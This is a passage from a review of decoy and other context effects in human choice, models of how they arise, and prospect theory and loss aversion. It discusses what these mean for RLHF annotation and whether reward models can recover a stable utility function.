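| Olive oil, small bottle as target | Size and fill level in a photo | 58% | 80% | Brendl and colleagues |
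| Logos | Typeface | 55% | 46% | Brendl and colleagues |
| Arrow signs | Colour and shape | 40% | 32% | Brendl and colleagues |

The result for televisions shown as photos is the least secure in the table. When Frederick and colleagues repeated that experiment with about 4,000 people browsing the web, the decoy again helped the target when quality was shown as a number, but it neither helped nor hurt the target when quality was shown in a photo.

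The largest recent test is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In a registered report, a journal accepts the plan of a study before the researchers collect the data, so the results cannot affect whether it is published. Hasan and colleagues recruited 2,293 people online, about 2,000 of whom chose among three versions of everyday products such as paper towels and laptops. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether each option had its own row or its own column, and the order of the options. The attraction effect appeared in 23 of the 24 combinations. In many of these, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

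An effect of that size probably violates regularity as well as IIA. If people choose the target 1.5 times as often as the competitor, the target gets 60% of the choices between the two. Even if one person in ten picks the decoy, the target gets 54% of all choices.

Hasan and colleagues chose some of their products because those products had produced strong effects in an earlier study. When they analysed apartments, laptops and cars separately, using ratings they had written themselves, the attraction effect was significant in only 11 of the 24 combinations, though each test had only about half as much data. They also did not use photographs or familiar brands. Their results are therefore compatible with Yang and Lynn's. The attraction effect is reliable when a table or graph shows each option's attributes and more is always better, but much less so when people look at real things or read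 about them.

### Layout, time and experience

Small changes in how options are displayed can also affect choices. Spektor and colleagues describe studies in which people saw the same information in tables with the rows and columns swapped. When each option had its own row, the attraction and compromise effects appeared and the similarity effect reversed. The similarity effect appeared when each option had its own column, but the compromise effect then reversed and the attraction effect was weak or absent.

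Hasan and colleagues did not find this difference for the attraction effect. They suggest that 12 questions per person may have been too few for people to develop shortcuts that depend on the layout. They did find that the effect was weakest when the competitor was between the target and the decoy, probably because people were less likely to compare the target and decoy when they weren't side by side.

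Arranging options in a triangle can turn the attraction effect into a repulsion effect. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) showed 55 people sets of three gambles arranged this way, with coloured bars for the possible winnings. The decoy made people less likely to choose the target. The same happened when participants saw the same bars and had to say which option's bars were fullest. Eye tracking showed that the repulsion effect was weaker in people who tended to compare the options one attribute at a time.

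Attraction and compromise effects also take time to develop. According to the review by Spektor and colleagues, both get weaker when people have to answer quickly. In data from eight experiments without a deadline, the attraction effect was reversed in the fastest decisions and took its usual form in slower ones, so an average over all decisions can hide two opposite effects. The similarity effect, by contrast, can appear when people have only a quarter of a second to choose.

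When people learn about gambles by trying them and seeing what they pay, instead of reading the odds, the attraction effect shrinks, disappears or reverses. The compromise effect reverses, and the similarity effect stays the same. Job choices in Liu and Trueblood's study also shifted in the reverse direction, but Hasan and colleagues note that this happened under a wide variety of conditions, so experience may not have been the cause.

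### A flaw in how researchers measure the effects

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies calculate the effect. Many recent studies show people the same A and B in two sets, one with a decoy that should favour A and one with a decoy that should favour B. The researchers add up how often people chose the target across both sets and divide by the number of times they chose either the target or the competitor. If the result is above 50%, they report a context effect.

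Katsimpokis and colleagues show that this can produce an effect from nothing. Suppose that in the set that favours A, someone chooses A 30 times and B 20 times. In the set that favours B, she chooses B 10 times and A 15 times, and spends her remaining choices on the third option. She prefers A to B at the same odds of 3 to 2 in both sets, so the context has had no effect on her preference between them. But the pooled calculation gives

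$$\frac{30 + 10}{30 + 20 + 10 + 15} \approx 53\%,$$

which looks like a small context effect. The error arises because the first set contributes 50 choices and the second only 25. Calculating the target's share separately in each set gives 60% and 40%, and the average of these is 50%, the correct answer.

Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published studies, each of which had tested all three effects. The corrected measure changed the conclusion in 4 of the 15 cases. Two similarity effects and one compromise effect disappeared, and one compromise effect appeared that the pooled measure had not shown. The conclusions about the attraction effect did not change, because people rarely choose an attraction decoy, so the two sets contribute similar numbers of choices.

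Even the corrected measure leaves out choices of the decoy, so it tests only IIA. To test regularity, Katsimpokis and colleagues calculated the target's share of all choices in four of the studies. The attraction effect was smaller on this measure in all four, and it was no longer detectable in the experiment with rectangles. The evidence that context changes the odds between two options is therefore stronger than the evidence that a decoy makes an option more popular overall.

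Group averages can also hide differences between people. In one of the reanalysed studies, with 134 participants, people who showed a strong compromise effect also tended to show a strong attraction effect (correlation 0.55) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (−0.77). If a group also includes people with the opposite pattern, the effects may partly cancel out in the average.

### How far apart the options are

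Most experiments on the attraction effect use a target and competitor of about equal value, so people lose little if a decoy sways their choice. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when one of the two is better. The options were gambles, and the experimenters varied the difference in expected value (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it).

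In the first experiment, the gambles had expected values between 8 and 17 points. The decoy affected choices when the target and competitor were equal or 3 points apart, but had no clear effect at gaps of 6 or 9 points. A second set of experiments used percentage differences. When people read the gambles as sentences, the attraction effect got steadily weaker as the gap grew. It was still detectable when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other, but gone when one was worth four times as much.

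The cut-off varies with the display. When Farmer and colleagues used grids of coloured squares to show the prizes and probabilities, the effect was smaller at the largest gap but still statistically significant. Both that result and the one for gambles worth twice as much depended on excluding people who often chose the decoy. Expected value is only a rough guide to what people want, since someone who dislikes risk may reasonably choose a safer gamble with a lower average payout.

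Farmer and colleagues found that a decoy can lead people to choose an option that pays less on average, so context effects do more than break ties between equally good options. But large differences in value mostly override these effects. A model with fixed utilities could therefore predict easy choices well and still be wrong when the options are close in value.

### Which annotation tasks are most exposed

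A standard RLHF comparison has only two answers, so there is no third answer to act as a decoy. The risk arises when an annotator ranks several answers or picks the best one. Developers often get these answers by running the same AI system several times, which can easily produce a target and a decoy by accident. For example, two answers might give nearly the same explanation, but with an extra mistake in one of them. If a third answer takes a different approach and is about as good as the better of the two, the flawed version could affect which of the good answers the annotator prefers.

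The direction of the effect is hard to predict. An attraction effect is more likely if the interface shows numerical ratings for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, or if the answers differ in a visible amount, such as length. It is also more likely if the two similar answers appear side by side and the annotator takes her time. But annotators mostly read prose, and Yang and Lynn found that verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller. Differences in tone or style may work more like differences in typeface, in which case the flawed copy would hurt the answer it resembles.

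Developers cannot work out how much to correct for this from experiments with bikes, gambles and olive oil. They could test it directly by showing some annotators two answers alone and others the same two answers with a third, then comparing the two groups' odds of choosing one of the original answers over the other. Pairs that split annotators almost evenly would be the most useful to test, since Farmer and colleagues' results suggest that a much better answer will usually win whatever other answers are shown.

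## Models of the process behind context-dependent choice

Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built several kinds of model to explain how a third option changes a choice between two others. In some, each option has a value, which the other options rescale or help the person estimate. In others, no option has a value of its own, and the person chooses through a series of comparisons between attributes. This difference matters for reward models because developers can recover a utility function from people's choices only if people have one.

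We can compare the models using the bikes from the attraction effect. Suppose bike A scores 7 out of 10 for lightness and 3 for cheapness, and bike B scores 3 and 7. A shopper who cares equally about both attributes has no reason to prefer one bike over the other. The shop then adds a decoy, bike D, which scores 6 and 2, slightly worse than A on both attributes.

### Evidence accumulation

In an evidence accumulation model, each option has a running total. The person attends to one attribute at a time, compares the options on it and adds the differences to the totals. She chooses when one total reaches a threshold or when time runs out, so the model predicts both her choice and how long it takes.

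Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed decision field theory in 1993 for choices between two options, and with Robert Roe they extended it to larger sets in 2001. The totals change at each step according to

$$P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + V(t+1).$$

Here $P$ is the list of running totals and $V$ is the new evidence. For each option, the new evidence is its score on the attribute the person is attending to, minus the average score of the other options, plus random noise. The matrix $S$ sets how much of each total carries over to the next step and how strongly the options inhibit one another. Similar options inhibit each other more.

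When the shopper attends to lightness, A gains 2.5, B loses 3.5 and D gains 1. When she attends to cheapness, A loses 1.5, B gains 4.5 and D loses 3. If she divides her attention equally, the average evidence per step is 0.5 each for A and B and −1 for D, so the comparisons alone leave A and B tied.

Inhibition breaks the tie between A and B in A's favor. Suppose that at each step, 80% of each option's total carries over, 10% of D's total is subtracted from A's, and 10% of A's is subtracted from D's. B is too different from the other two to be involved. Because D's total is negative, subtracting part of it raises A's. After two steps the average totals are 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, and after three they are about 1.49 and 1.22.

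Shifts in attention alone are enough to produce the similarity effect in the model. The totals for two similar bikes rise and fall together, so these bikes split the wins whenever their shared strength gets the most attention, while the dissimilar bike keeps all of its wins. In the compromise effect, the middle option inhibits both extremes, so their totals tend to be high when its total is low. The extremes therefore split wins with each other.

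Critics object that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. In *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, Noguchi and Stewart (2018) reply that neurons can drop below their usual level of firing. But they also describe an odd prediction, which nobody had tested at the time. If the shop adds another bike slightly worse than D, the new bike should boost D, and D should then inhibit A. A second bad bike would therefore undo the effect of the first.

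Later models replace the inhibition with other mechanisms. In the leaky competing accumulator, disadvantages count for more than advantages. B has two large disadvantages, because it is much heavier than both A and D, whereas A has only one. The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator gives small differences extra weight, so A's small advantages over D count for a lot. Noguchi and Stewart cite work showing that small changes to the options' attributes can make the second model predict a reversed attraction effect.

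*Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, by Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, uses a simpler rule without inhibition or special weights. The person compares two options on one attribute at a time. While she compares A and D on cheapness, A's total rises at a rate of 1, D's falls at the same rate and B's doesn't change. In simulations, all three context effects appear if people spend more time comparing similar options, and the attraction and compromise effects reverse if they spend more time comparing dissimilar ones.

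This could explain why context effects depend so much on screen layout, and Trueblood and colleagues report supporting evidence from experiments with 317 people. But the model is hard to refute from choices alone because it can produce an effect, no effect or the reverse effect. To test it properly, researchers have to measure or control where people look.

### Decision by sampling

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006. In this theory, people have no internal scale for money, weight or anything else. They judge an amount by comparing it with others from the current options and from memory, and its worth is the share of these comparisons in which it is better.

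Suppose someone selling a lamp gets an offer of £20. If the other prices in her mind are £5, £10, £30 and £40, the offer beats half of them and is worth 0.5. If they are £5, £10, £12 and £15, it beats all of them and is worth 1. (For a buyer, who wants a low price, £20 would beat half of the first list and none of the second.)

Stewart and his colleagues tested this on shoppers leaving a supermarket. Each shopper chose between a 55% chance of winning £0.50 and a 15% chance of winning £1.50. The more prices on the shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely she was to choose the gamble for £1.50. Those prices were unrelated to the gambles, but they widened the gap in rank between the two prizes.

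The same reasoning applies to the amounts an experimenter uses. A prize of £200 is larger than five of the seven amounts in the set £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, so its rank is 0.71. In the set £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, it is larger than two of the six, so its rank is 0.33. When Stewart and colleagues gave different people gambles with differently spaced prizes, the utility curves they fitted to the choices changed shape as the theory predicted. A researcher who saw only one of these groups would have attributed the shape of its curve to the people rather than to the spacing of the prizes.

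**The version for several options.** Noguchi and Stewart extended the theory to explain context effects. They based their assumptions on studies of eye movements:

- People's eyes go back and forth between two options on one attribute before moving on, so the model makes one such comparison at a time.
- People look back and forth most often between similar options, so similar amounts are more likely to come up for comparison.
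- In the last second or so before a choice, people look more and more at the option they are about to pick. In simulations that Stewart published with Timothy Mullett in 2016, this pattern appeared only when a decision depended on one option getting far enough ahead of the others, rather than on its total reaching a fixed level. The model therefore uses a lead as its stopping rule.

The distance from an amount $a$ to another amount $x$ is their difference as a fraction of $x$, or $|a-x|/|x|$. The chance that $a$ comes up for comparison is proportional to the sum of $e^{-3 \times \text{distance}}$ over the other amounts in mind. If $a$ is better than $x$ by a fraction $d$, it wins the comparison with probability $\sigma(50(d - 0.1))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An advantage of 10% therefore wins half the time, and an advantage of 20% wins more than 99% of the time. Each win adds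 one unit of evidence, however large the advantage.

Bike A can win three of its four possible comparisons, because it beats D on both attributes and B on lightness. B can win two and D only one. A also comes up for comparison more often because it is similar to D. In the compromise effect, each option can win two of its four comparisons, but the middle one comes up most often because it is closest to the others. In the similarity effect, the two similar options differ too little for either to beat the other reliably.

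When people know a product well, they can also compare it with many examples they remember, so the current set of options influences them less. This fits evidence that familiarity weakens the attraction and compromise effects.

Counting wins without their size can favor a small advantage over a large one, though. Suppose one option scores 20 and 10 on two attributes and another scores 10 and 12. The first is twice as good on one attribute, while the second is only a fifth better on the other. With Noguchi and Stewart's settings and nothing sampled from memory, evidence for the second option arrives about 11 times as often, because amounts that are far apart are rarely compared. Sampling values from memory could weaken this result, but people usually choose the option with the larger advantage, as Farmer and colleagues found with gambles.

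### Normalisation

Normalisation models start from the limited firing rate of neurons. A neuron can fire between zero and a few hundred times a second, and it has to use this range to represent values as different as those of a biscuit and a house. One solution is to represent the value of each option relative to the values of the others present.

**Dividing by the sum.** In divisive normalisation, the response to option A is proportional to its value divided by the total value of the options. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, give the formula for three options as

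$$R_A = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + v_C}.$$

If A is worth 6, B is worth 4 and C is worth nothing, the responses to A and B are 0.6 and 0.4. If C is worth 4, the responses to A and B fall to 0.43 and 0.29, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. If the noise in the responses stays the same, people will confuse A and B more often and choose the better one less reliably. This prediction depends on the noise, because the ratio between the responses is still 3 to 2, and Luce's rule applied directly to them would give the same odds of choosing A over B.

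Because A's response always stays above B's, this formula can't explain why a decoy would reverse a preference. It does predict a "distractor effect", in which a more valuable third option makes people worse at choosing between the other two. *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013) reported this effect in humans and monkeys. The result was influential because it connected a violation of IIA to a calculation that neuroscientists had found throughout the sensory system.

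*Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* (Gluth, Kern and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered direct replication that did not reproduce the human result. It used snack foods and analysed data from 102 participants. The values of the two better snacks had large effects on which of them people chose, with standardised coefficients of 1.11 and −0.81, but the coefficient for the third snack was −0.01. The sample was probably large enough, since the same test detected normalisation in 87% of simulated experiments that included it. A second experiment with eye tracking also found no effect, and the data favoured no effect by a factor of 158.

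Gluth and colleagues also found a flaw in the measure that Louie and colleagues had used, which was the third option's value divided by the average value of the other two. If the third option is worth 1, the other two must add up to 2.5 for the measure to equal 0.8. Both are worth more than 1, so they can differ by at most 0.5. For the measure to equal 0.4, they must add up to 5 and can differ by as much as 3. High scores therefore tend to come from choices between options of similar value, where people make more mistakes anyway. When Gluth and colleagues simulated people with no normalisation, comparing high and low scores still produced a significant result 27% of the time.

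When the third snack was valuable, people did decide more slowly and looked at it for longer. Gluth and colleagues therefore think that value affects these decisions through attention. Summerfield and Dumbalska call the failed replication convincing but point out that it doesn't challenge the monkey data. The monkeys responded about ten times faster than people and showed an even stronger effect, which would be hard to explain by shifts of gaze.

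Other researchers have reported the opposite effect, in which a valuable third option makes the choice easier. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* argues that both effects are present in data from three sites. Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed five such datasets with 144 participants and traced the helpful effect to the particular gambles used in the experiments. Participants had also chosen between the same pairs of gambles without a third one. Their accuracy on those pairs rose in the same way with the value of the missing gamble, although they could not have been reacting to it.

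In Cao and colleagues' explanation, people in these experiments tended to add a gamble's prize and probability instead of multiplying them, and the pairs shown with valuable distractors happened to be easier to tell apart by addition. With this corrected, a modest harmful effect remained. Normalisation predicts an effect in this direction, but they think it may be a by-product of ordinary attraction and repulsion effects.

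**Dividing by the range.** Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, apply normalisation to each attribute separately. In the simplest version of their model, the response to a score $s$ is

$$r(s) = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores present. The value of an option is the weighted sum of its responses.

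With only bikes A and B present, each gets 1 on its better attribute and 0 on its worse one, so their totals tie at 1. Adding D leaves the range for lightness unchanged but widens the range for cheapness from 3–7 to 2–7. A's response on cheapness rises from 0 to 0.2, which raises its total to 1.2, while B's total stays at 1. A decoy with a cheapness score of 1 would widen the range further and raise A's total to 1.33.

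Soltani and colleagues tested this by showing participants three gambles for eight seconds. One gamble, the decoy, then disappeared, and participants had two seconds to choose between the other two. They chose a gamble more often if the decoy had been worse than it, and less often if the decoy had been better. Decoys further from that gamble had stronger effects, as the model predicts.

The model produces the similarity effect only with extra assumptions, and the simple version above doesn't produce the compromise effect. For example, if the shop adds a bike that scores 10 for lightness and 0 for cheapness, A and B still tie at 1.

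People also differ in ways that rescaling alone does not explain. Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019), in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, studied 108 people and found one group with strong, consistent decoy effects and another without them. To fit both groups, they had to let decoys change the weight of each attribute as well as its scale. They identified the groups only after seeing the data, so the split needs confirmation. They also included gambles with much larger prizes and probabilities on a fifth of the trials, but found no detectable difference in the decoy effects. In this task, the options on the screen seem to have mattered more than those from earlier trials.

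*A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason why the brain might rescale values. In its model, the value of a reward is the reward minus what the person expected, multiplied by a number. This number is larger when the person is less sure of the average reward and when individual rewards vary less around that average. If the number is 0.5, a reward of 10 is worth +1 to someone who expected 8 and −2 to someone who expected 14.

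### Using other options as information

All the models so far treat context effects as a by-product of how the mind or brain works. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) argues that a sensible person with imperfect information should show these effects.

They consider a person choosing between gambles. She has two sources of information. One is a rough calculation of what each gamble is worth,

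$$M_i = p_i^{\alpha}\,U(v_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of winning, $v_i$ is the prize, $U$ is a fixed utility function, $\alpha$ allows her to misjudge probabilities and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The other is a set of rankings, also subject to error, of which gamble has the better chance and which has the bigger prize. She combines both with her experience of what gambles are usually like, works out the expected value of each gamble and picks the highest.

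A simple case shows why the rankings are informative. Suppose that, in her experience, chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, prizes are spread evenly from £0 to £100, and the two are unrelated. She can't judge the size of any chance or prize, but she can see how the gambles rank on each. Gamble A has a better chance than gamble B, and B has a bigger prize. Gamble D has a smaller prize than either and a chance between theirs, so A beats D on both chance and prize, while B beats it only on prize.

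| Gambles present | Gamble | Average chance given its rank | Average prize given its rank | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 67% | £33 | £22 |
| A and B | B | 33% | £67 | £22 |
| A, B and D | A | 75% | £50 | £37.50 |
| A, B and D | B | 25% | £75 | £18.75 |
| A, B and D | D | 50% | £25 | £12.50 |

She has no reason to prefer either gamble when there are only two. Adding the third gives A the best chance of winning and the middle prize, while B has the best prize but the worst chance, so A is the better bet. The compromise effect follows in the same way. If the third gamble instead puts A in the middle on both chance and prize, A is worth £25 on average and the other two are worth £18.75 each.

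Howes and colleagues also give a version that needs no attributes. Suppose three options, A, B and D, have utilities drawn at random from the same distribution. Before a person learns anything about them, the chance that A is better than B is one half. The person then learns that A is better than D. Three of the six possible orders, from best to worst, are consistent with this: ABD, ADB and BAD. A is ahead of B in two of the three, so the chance that A is better than B rises to two thirds.

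Simulated people who used both the rough calculation and the rankings earned more than those who used only one. When the calculation had no error, the context effects disappeared, because someone who knows exactly what each gamble is worth has nothing to learn from the rankings. Howes and colleagues then fitted the model to an experiment by Douglas Wedell, in which people chose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The model reproduced the attraction effect for the three decoy positions where Wedell had found it, and showed no effect for a fourth, where he had found none. After they adjusted three settings, the model's predictions were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

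The evidence is less clear for decoys that are better than one of the options but unavailable. The model predicts that such a decoy will make the option it beats less popular. Soltani and colleagues found this with gambles, but experiments with consumer products have often found the reverse. In one such experiment with 262 people, only 27 consistently behaved as the model predicts, and 79 consistently did the opposite. Repulsion effects are also hard to explain with this account. In the simulations, more error in the rankings makes the attraction effect smaller but doesn't turn it into repulsion.

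The argument also assumes that D is an independent option, so that beating it is a sign of quality. If a shop instead makes D by taking A and raising its price, A will beat D however good A is, and the chance that A is better than B stays at one half. A shopper who still switches to A is using a rule that is sound for independent options but not for this one. An annotator would make the same mistake by favouring an AI answer because it beats a damaged copy of itself.

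Even so, this account shows that choices can depend on context even if values don't. In Howes and colleagues' model, $U$ never changes, and a new option changes only the person's estimate of what the existing options are worth. So although violations of regularity rule out random utility models, they don't rule out a fixed utility function.

### Which models leave a utility function to recover

| Model | What stays the same across menus | What the other options change |
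|---|---|---|
| Decision field theory | Scores on each attribute and the average attention each attribute gets | The comparisons and the inhibition |
| Decision by sampling | Which of two amounts is better | The rank of each amount |
| Divisive normalisation | A value for each option | The size of the gaps between values |
| Range normalisation | Scores on each attribute | The scale of each attribute |
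| Howes and colleagues | A utility function for outcomes | The estimate of each option's value |

Divisive normalisation and Howes and colleagues' account both assume a utility function that researchers could look for. To find it, researchers would have to know how the menu affected people's choices and correct for that when fitting scores to them. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* does this for divisive normalisation by building the formula into a standard economic model of choice. For Howes and colleagues' account, researchers would also need to know how noisy people's estimates are and what people expect options to be like.

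Decision field theory is harder to classify because it stores no value for any option, yet with only two options a person chooses as if each had a utility. The average evidence at each step is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two options' attributes, which equals the difference between their weighted attribute totals. A reward model fitted to pairs of answers could therefore predict the person's choices between two answers well, but its scores would still fail to predict what the person chooses when a third is added.

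Of these models, decision by sampling leaves the least stable utility information for a researcher to recover. A utility curve fitted to someone's choices reflects the amounts she had in mind at the time. The order of the amounts should carry over to a new setting, since £200 is better than £100 whatever else she remembers, but the spacing between their utilities may not. RLHF relies on both the order and the spacing.

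Choice data have not settled which model is right. Noguchi and Stewart fitted multialternative decision field theory, the linear ballistic accumulator and their own model to the choices of 353 people among products such as mouthwash and chocolates. Each model missed the size of some effects, and none predicted new choices measurably better than the others. All three also assume that people choose by comparing attributes, so the study could not show whether people have values for whole options. A more direct test would be to tell people the expected value of each gamble. If Howes and colleagues are right, people who want the highest expected value should then ignore the decoy, but they might still respond to it if their brains rescale each attribute by its range.

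## Reference points, losses and probabilities

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected to get. An outcome's value to someone can therefore change with the reference point, not just with the other options on offer.

In one 1979 problem, people imagined they had received 1,000 in Israeli currency. They then chose between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. In a second problem, other people imagined they had received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Only 31% of them took the certain loss. Yet in both problems the certain option leaves a person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves her with either 1,000 or 2,000. A utility function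 over final amounts must rank the two options the same way each time.

### Values, weights and a refused gamble

In the 1992 version, an outcome $z$ has the following value relative to a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0. \end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 means each extra pound matters slightly less the further it is from the reference point. The multiplier of 2.25, usually written $\lambda$, represents loss aversion by making a loss count for more than a gain of the same size.

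People also weight probabilities unevenly. The weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance counts as about 91%. If a gamble has several possible gains, the best one gets the weight of its own probability. Each of the others gets the increase in $w$ when its probability is added to those of the better gains. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values multiplied by their weights.

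Suppose someone can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins her £100 or loses her £60. She would gain £20 on average. Winning £100 has a value of $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$, and losing £60 has a value of $-2.25 \times 60^{0.88} \approx -82.6$. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.421 for gains and 0.454 for losses, so the toss is worth

$$0.421 \times 57.5 - 0.454 \times 82.6 \approx -13.3.$$

Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. If $\lambda$ were 1, the toss would be worth about 7.5 and she would accept. With $\lambda$ at 2.25, she would accept only if the prize were at least about £164.

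The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an ordinary utility function over total wealth can explain the refusal only if it also implies absurd choices. If the function makes someone refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, it must also make her refuse a toss that could lose her $1,000, however large the prize. This is because a utility curve that bends enough to matter over $100 has to become almost flat over thousands of dollars.

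Probability weighting explains why people's attitudes to risk depend on both the probability of an outcome and whether it is a gain or a loss. The table gives the certain amount that has the same value as each gamble under prospect theory.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning £100 | +£1.00 | +£3.72 |
| 99% chance of winning £100 | +£99.00 | +£90.00 |
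| 1% chance of losing £100 | −£1.00 | −£2.55 |
| 99% chance of losing £100 | −£99.00 | −£93.80 |

The same person would therefore buy a lottery ticket and insurance, both at a bad price.

A moving reference point could also affect reward models. For example, annotators might compare two AI answers worth 7 and 5 points on a hypothetical quality scale. If they expect a quality of 4, both answers are gains and the gap in value is about 1.6. If they are used to better systems and expect 8, both are losses and the gap is about 3.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer the better answer 84% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. The order of the answers stays the same, but the gap in value, which RLHF also uses, more than doubles.

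### How well the theory replicates

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. With all countries combined, the study reproduced the original results for 94% of the problems. It also reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used to argue against expected utility theory. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and one contrast testing for it held up in only 16% of the countries.

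Prospect theory could account for 91% of the responses to these contrasts and expected utility theory for 44%. The comparison slightly favors prospect theory, because any response that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. Individuals were less consistent than the averages suggest: the modal participant gave five responses that only prospect theory could explain. The study did not estimate $\lambda$, so it does not show how loss averse people are.

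### How large loss aversion is

The famous loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 is the median for only 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles without real payment (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*). Brown, Imai and colleagues collected 607 later estimates from 150 articles and found a median of 1.69, with 94% of estimates above 1. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10.

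Other methods give lower figures. In 2018, Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart refitted a single model to the original data from 17 articles and got an average coefficient of 1.31. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports loss aversion in all its experiments, at low and high stakes, but with coefficients of only 1.25 to 1.45. These differences affect even simple predictions. With the other 1992 figures unchanged, a person refuses the toss to win £100 or lose £60 only if her $\lambda$ is above about 1.45.

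| Estimate of $\lambda$ | Value | Prediction for the £100/£60 toss |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | Refuse |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | Refuse |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018 | 1.31 | Accept |
| *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* | 1.25 to 1.45 | Accept, but only just at the top of the range |

People also differ widely in loss aversion. In 2024, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues reported that about half of the US population is loss tolerant, meaning that gains count for at least as much as losses. They used representative surveys, whereas many earlier studies relied on students, and found loss aversion more often in people with high cognitive ability. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) studied 17,720 people in five samples and found less loss aversion among those with more knowledge and experience of the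 subject. These results can both be right, because general ability is different from familiarity with a subject, but they make it unlikely that one value of $\lambda$ suits every annotator and task.

### Whether the question set creates the curve

A harder challenge is that $\lambda$ may depend on the amounts used in the experiment. Decision by sampling predicts this because it assumes people value an amount by its rank among other amounts. If gains go up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $20 loss ranks as the largest loss while a $20 gain ranks lower among the gains, so people should appear loss averse. If the ranges are swapped, they should appear to care more about gains.

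*How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) reports four experiments that varied the ranges of gains and losses in 50/50 gambles. Loss aversion appeared when the range of gains was wider, disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when the range of losses was wider.

André and De Langhe (2021) object that the estimates come from different gambles in different conditions. When they analysed only the gambles that everyone had seen, the effect disappeared. The original result could arise even if people's values never change. Suppose a person values a gain at its square root and finds a loss of the same size exactly as bad, so they have no loss aversion. Value then rises by an average of 0.102 per dollar between $12 and $40, and by 0.144 per dollar between $6 and $20. A researcher who fits straight lines to gains from the wider range and losses from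 the narrower one will find a $\lambda$ of about 1.4, and swapping the ranges will give about 0.7.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) reply in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced* that the range does affect which gambles people accept, and that $\lambda$ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. André and De Langhe were not persuaded, and in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data* they call for data that only the theory under test predicts. Other experiments have kept the range fixed and changed how the amounts were spread within it. This slightly changed which gambles people accepted, and it reduced loss aversion but did not reverse it. The amounts people see probably do influence their choices, though much less than the first experiments implied.

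A similar dispute concerns the shape of the utility curve. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris had shifted the curve by changing the spacing of the prizes. In 2019 Despoina Alempaki led a partly adversarial collaboration that included Stewart and economists who doubted his account. The team reproduced the shift under many changes of design but offered an explanation other than decision by sampling.

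### Risk or difficulty

The economist Ryan Oprea proposed a different explanation for the whole pattern in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). In his experiment, people valued sets of 100 boxes with money in some of them. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box chosen at random, while in the "mirror" version she received the average contents of all the boxes. If ten boxes held $25 each and the rest were empty, the lottery offered a 10% chance of $25, and the mirror paid $2.50 for certain.

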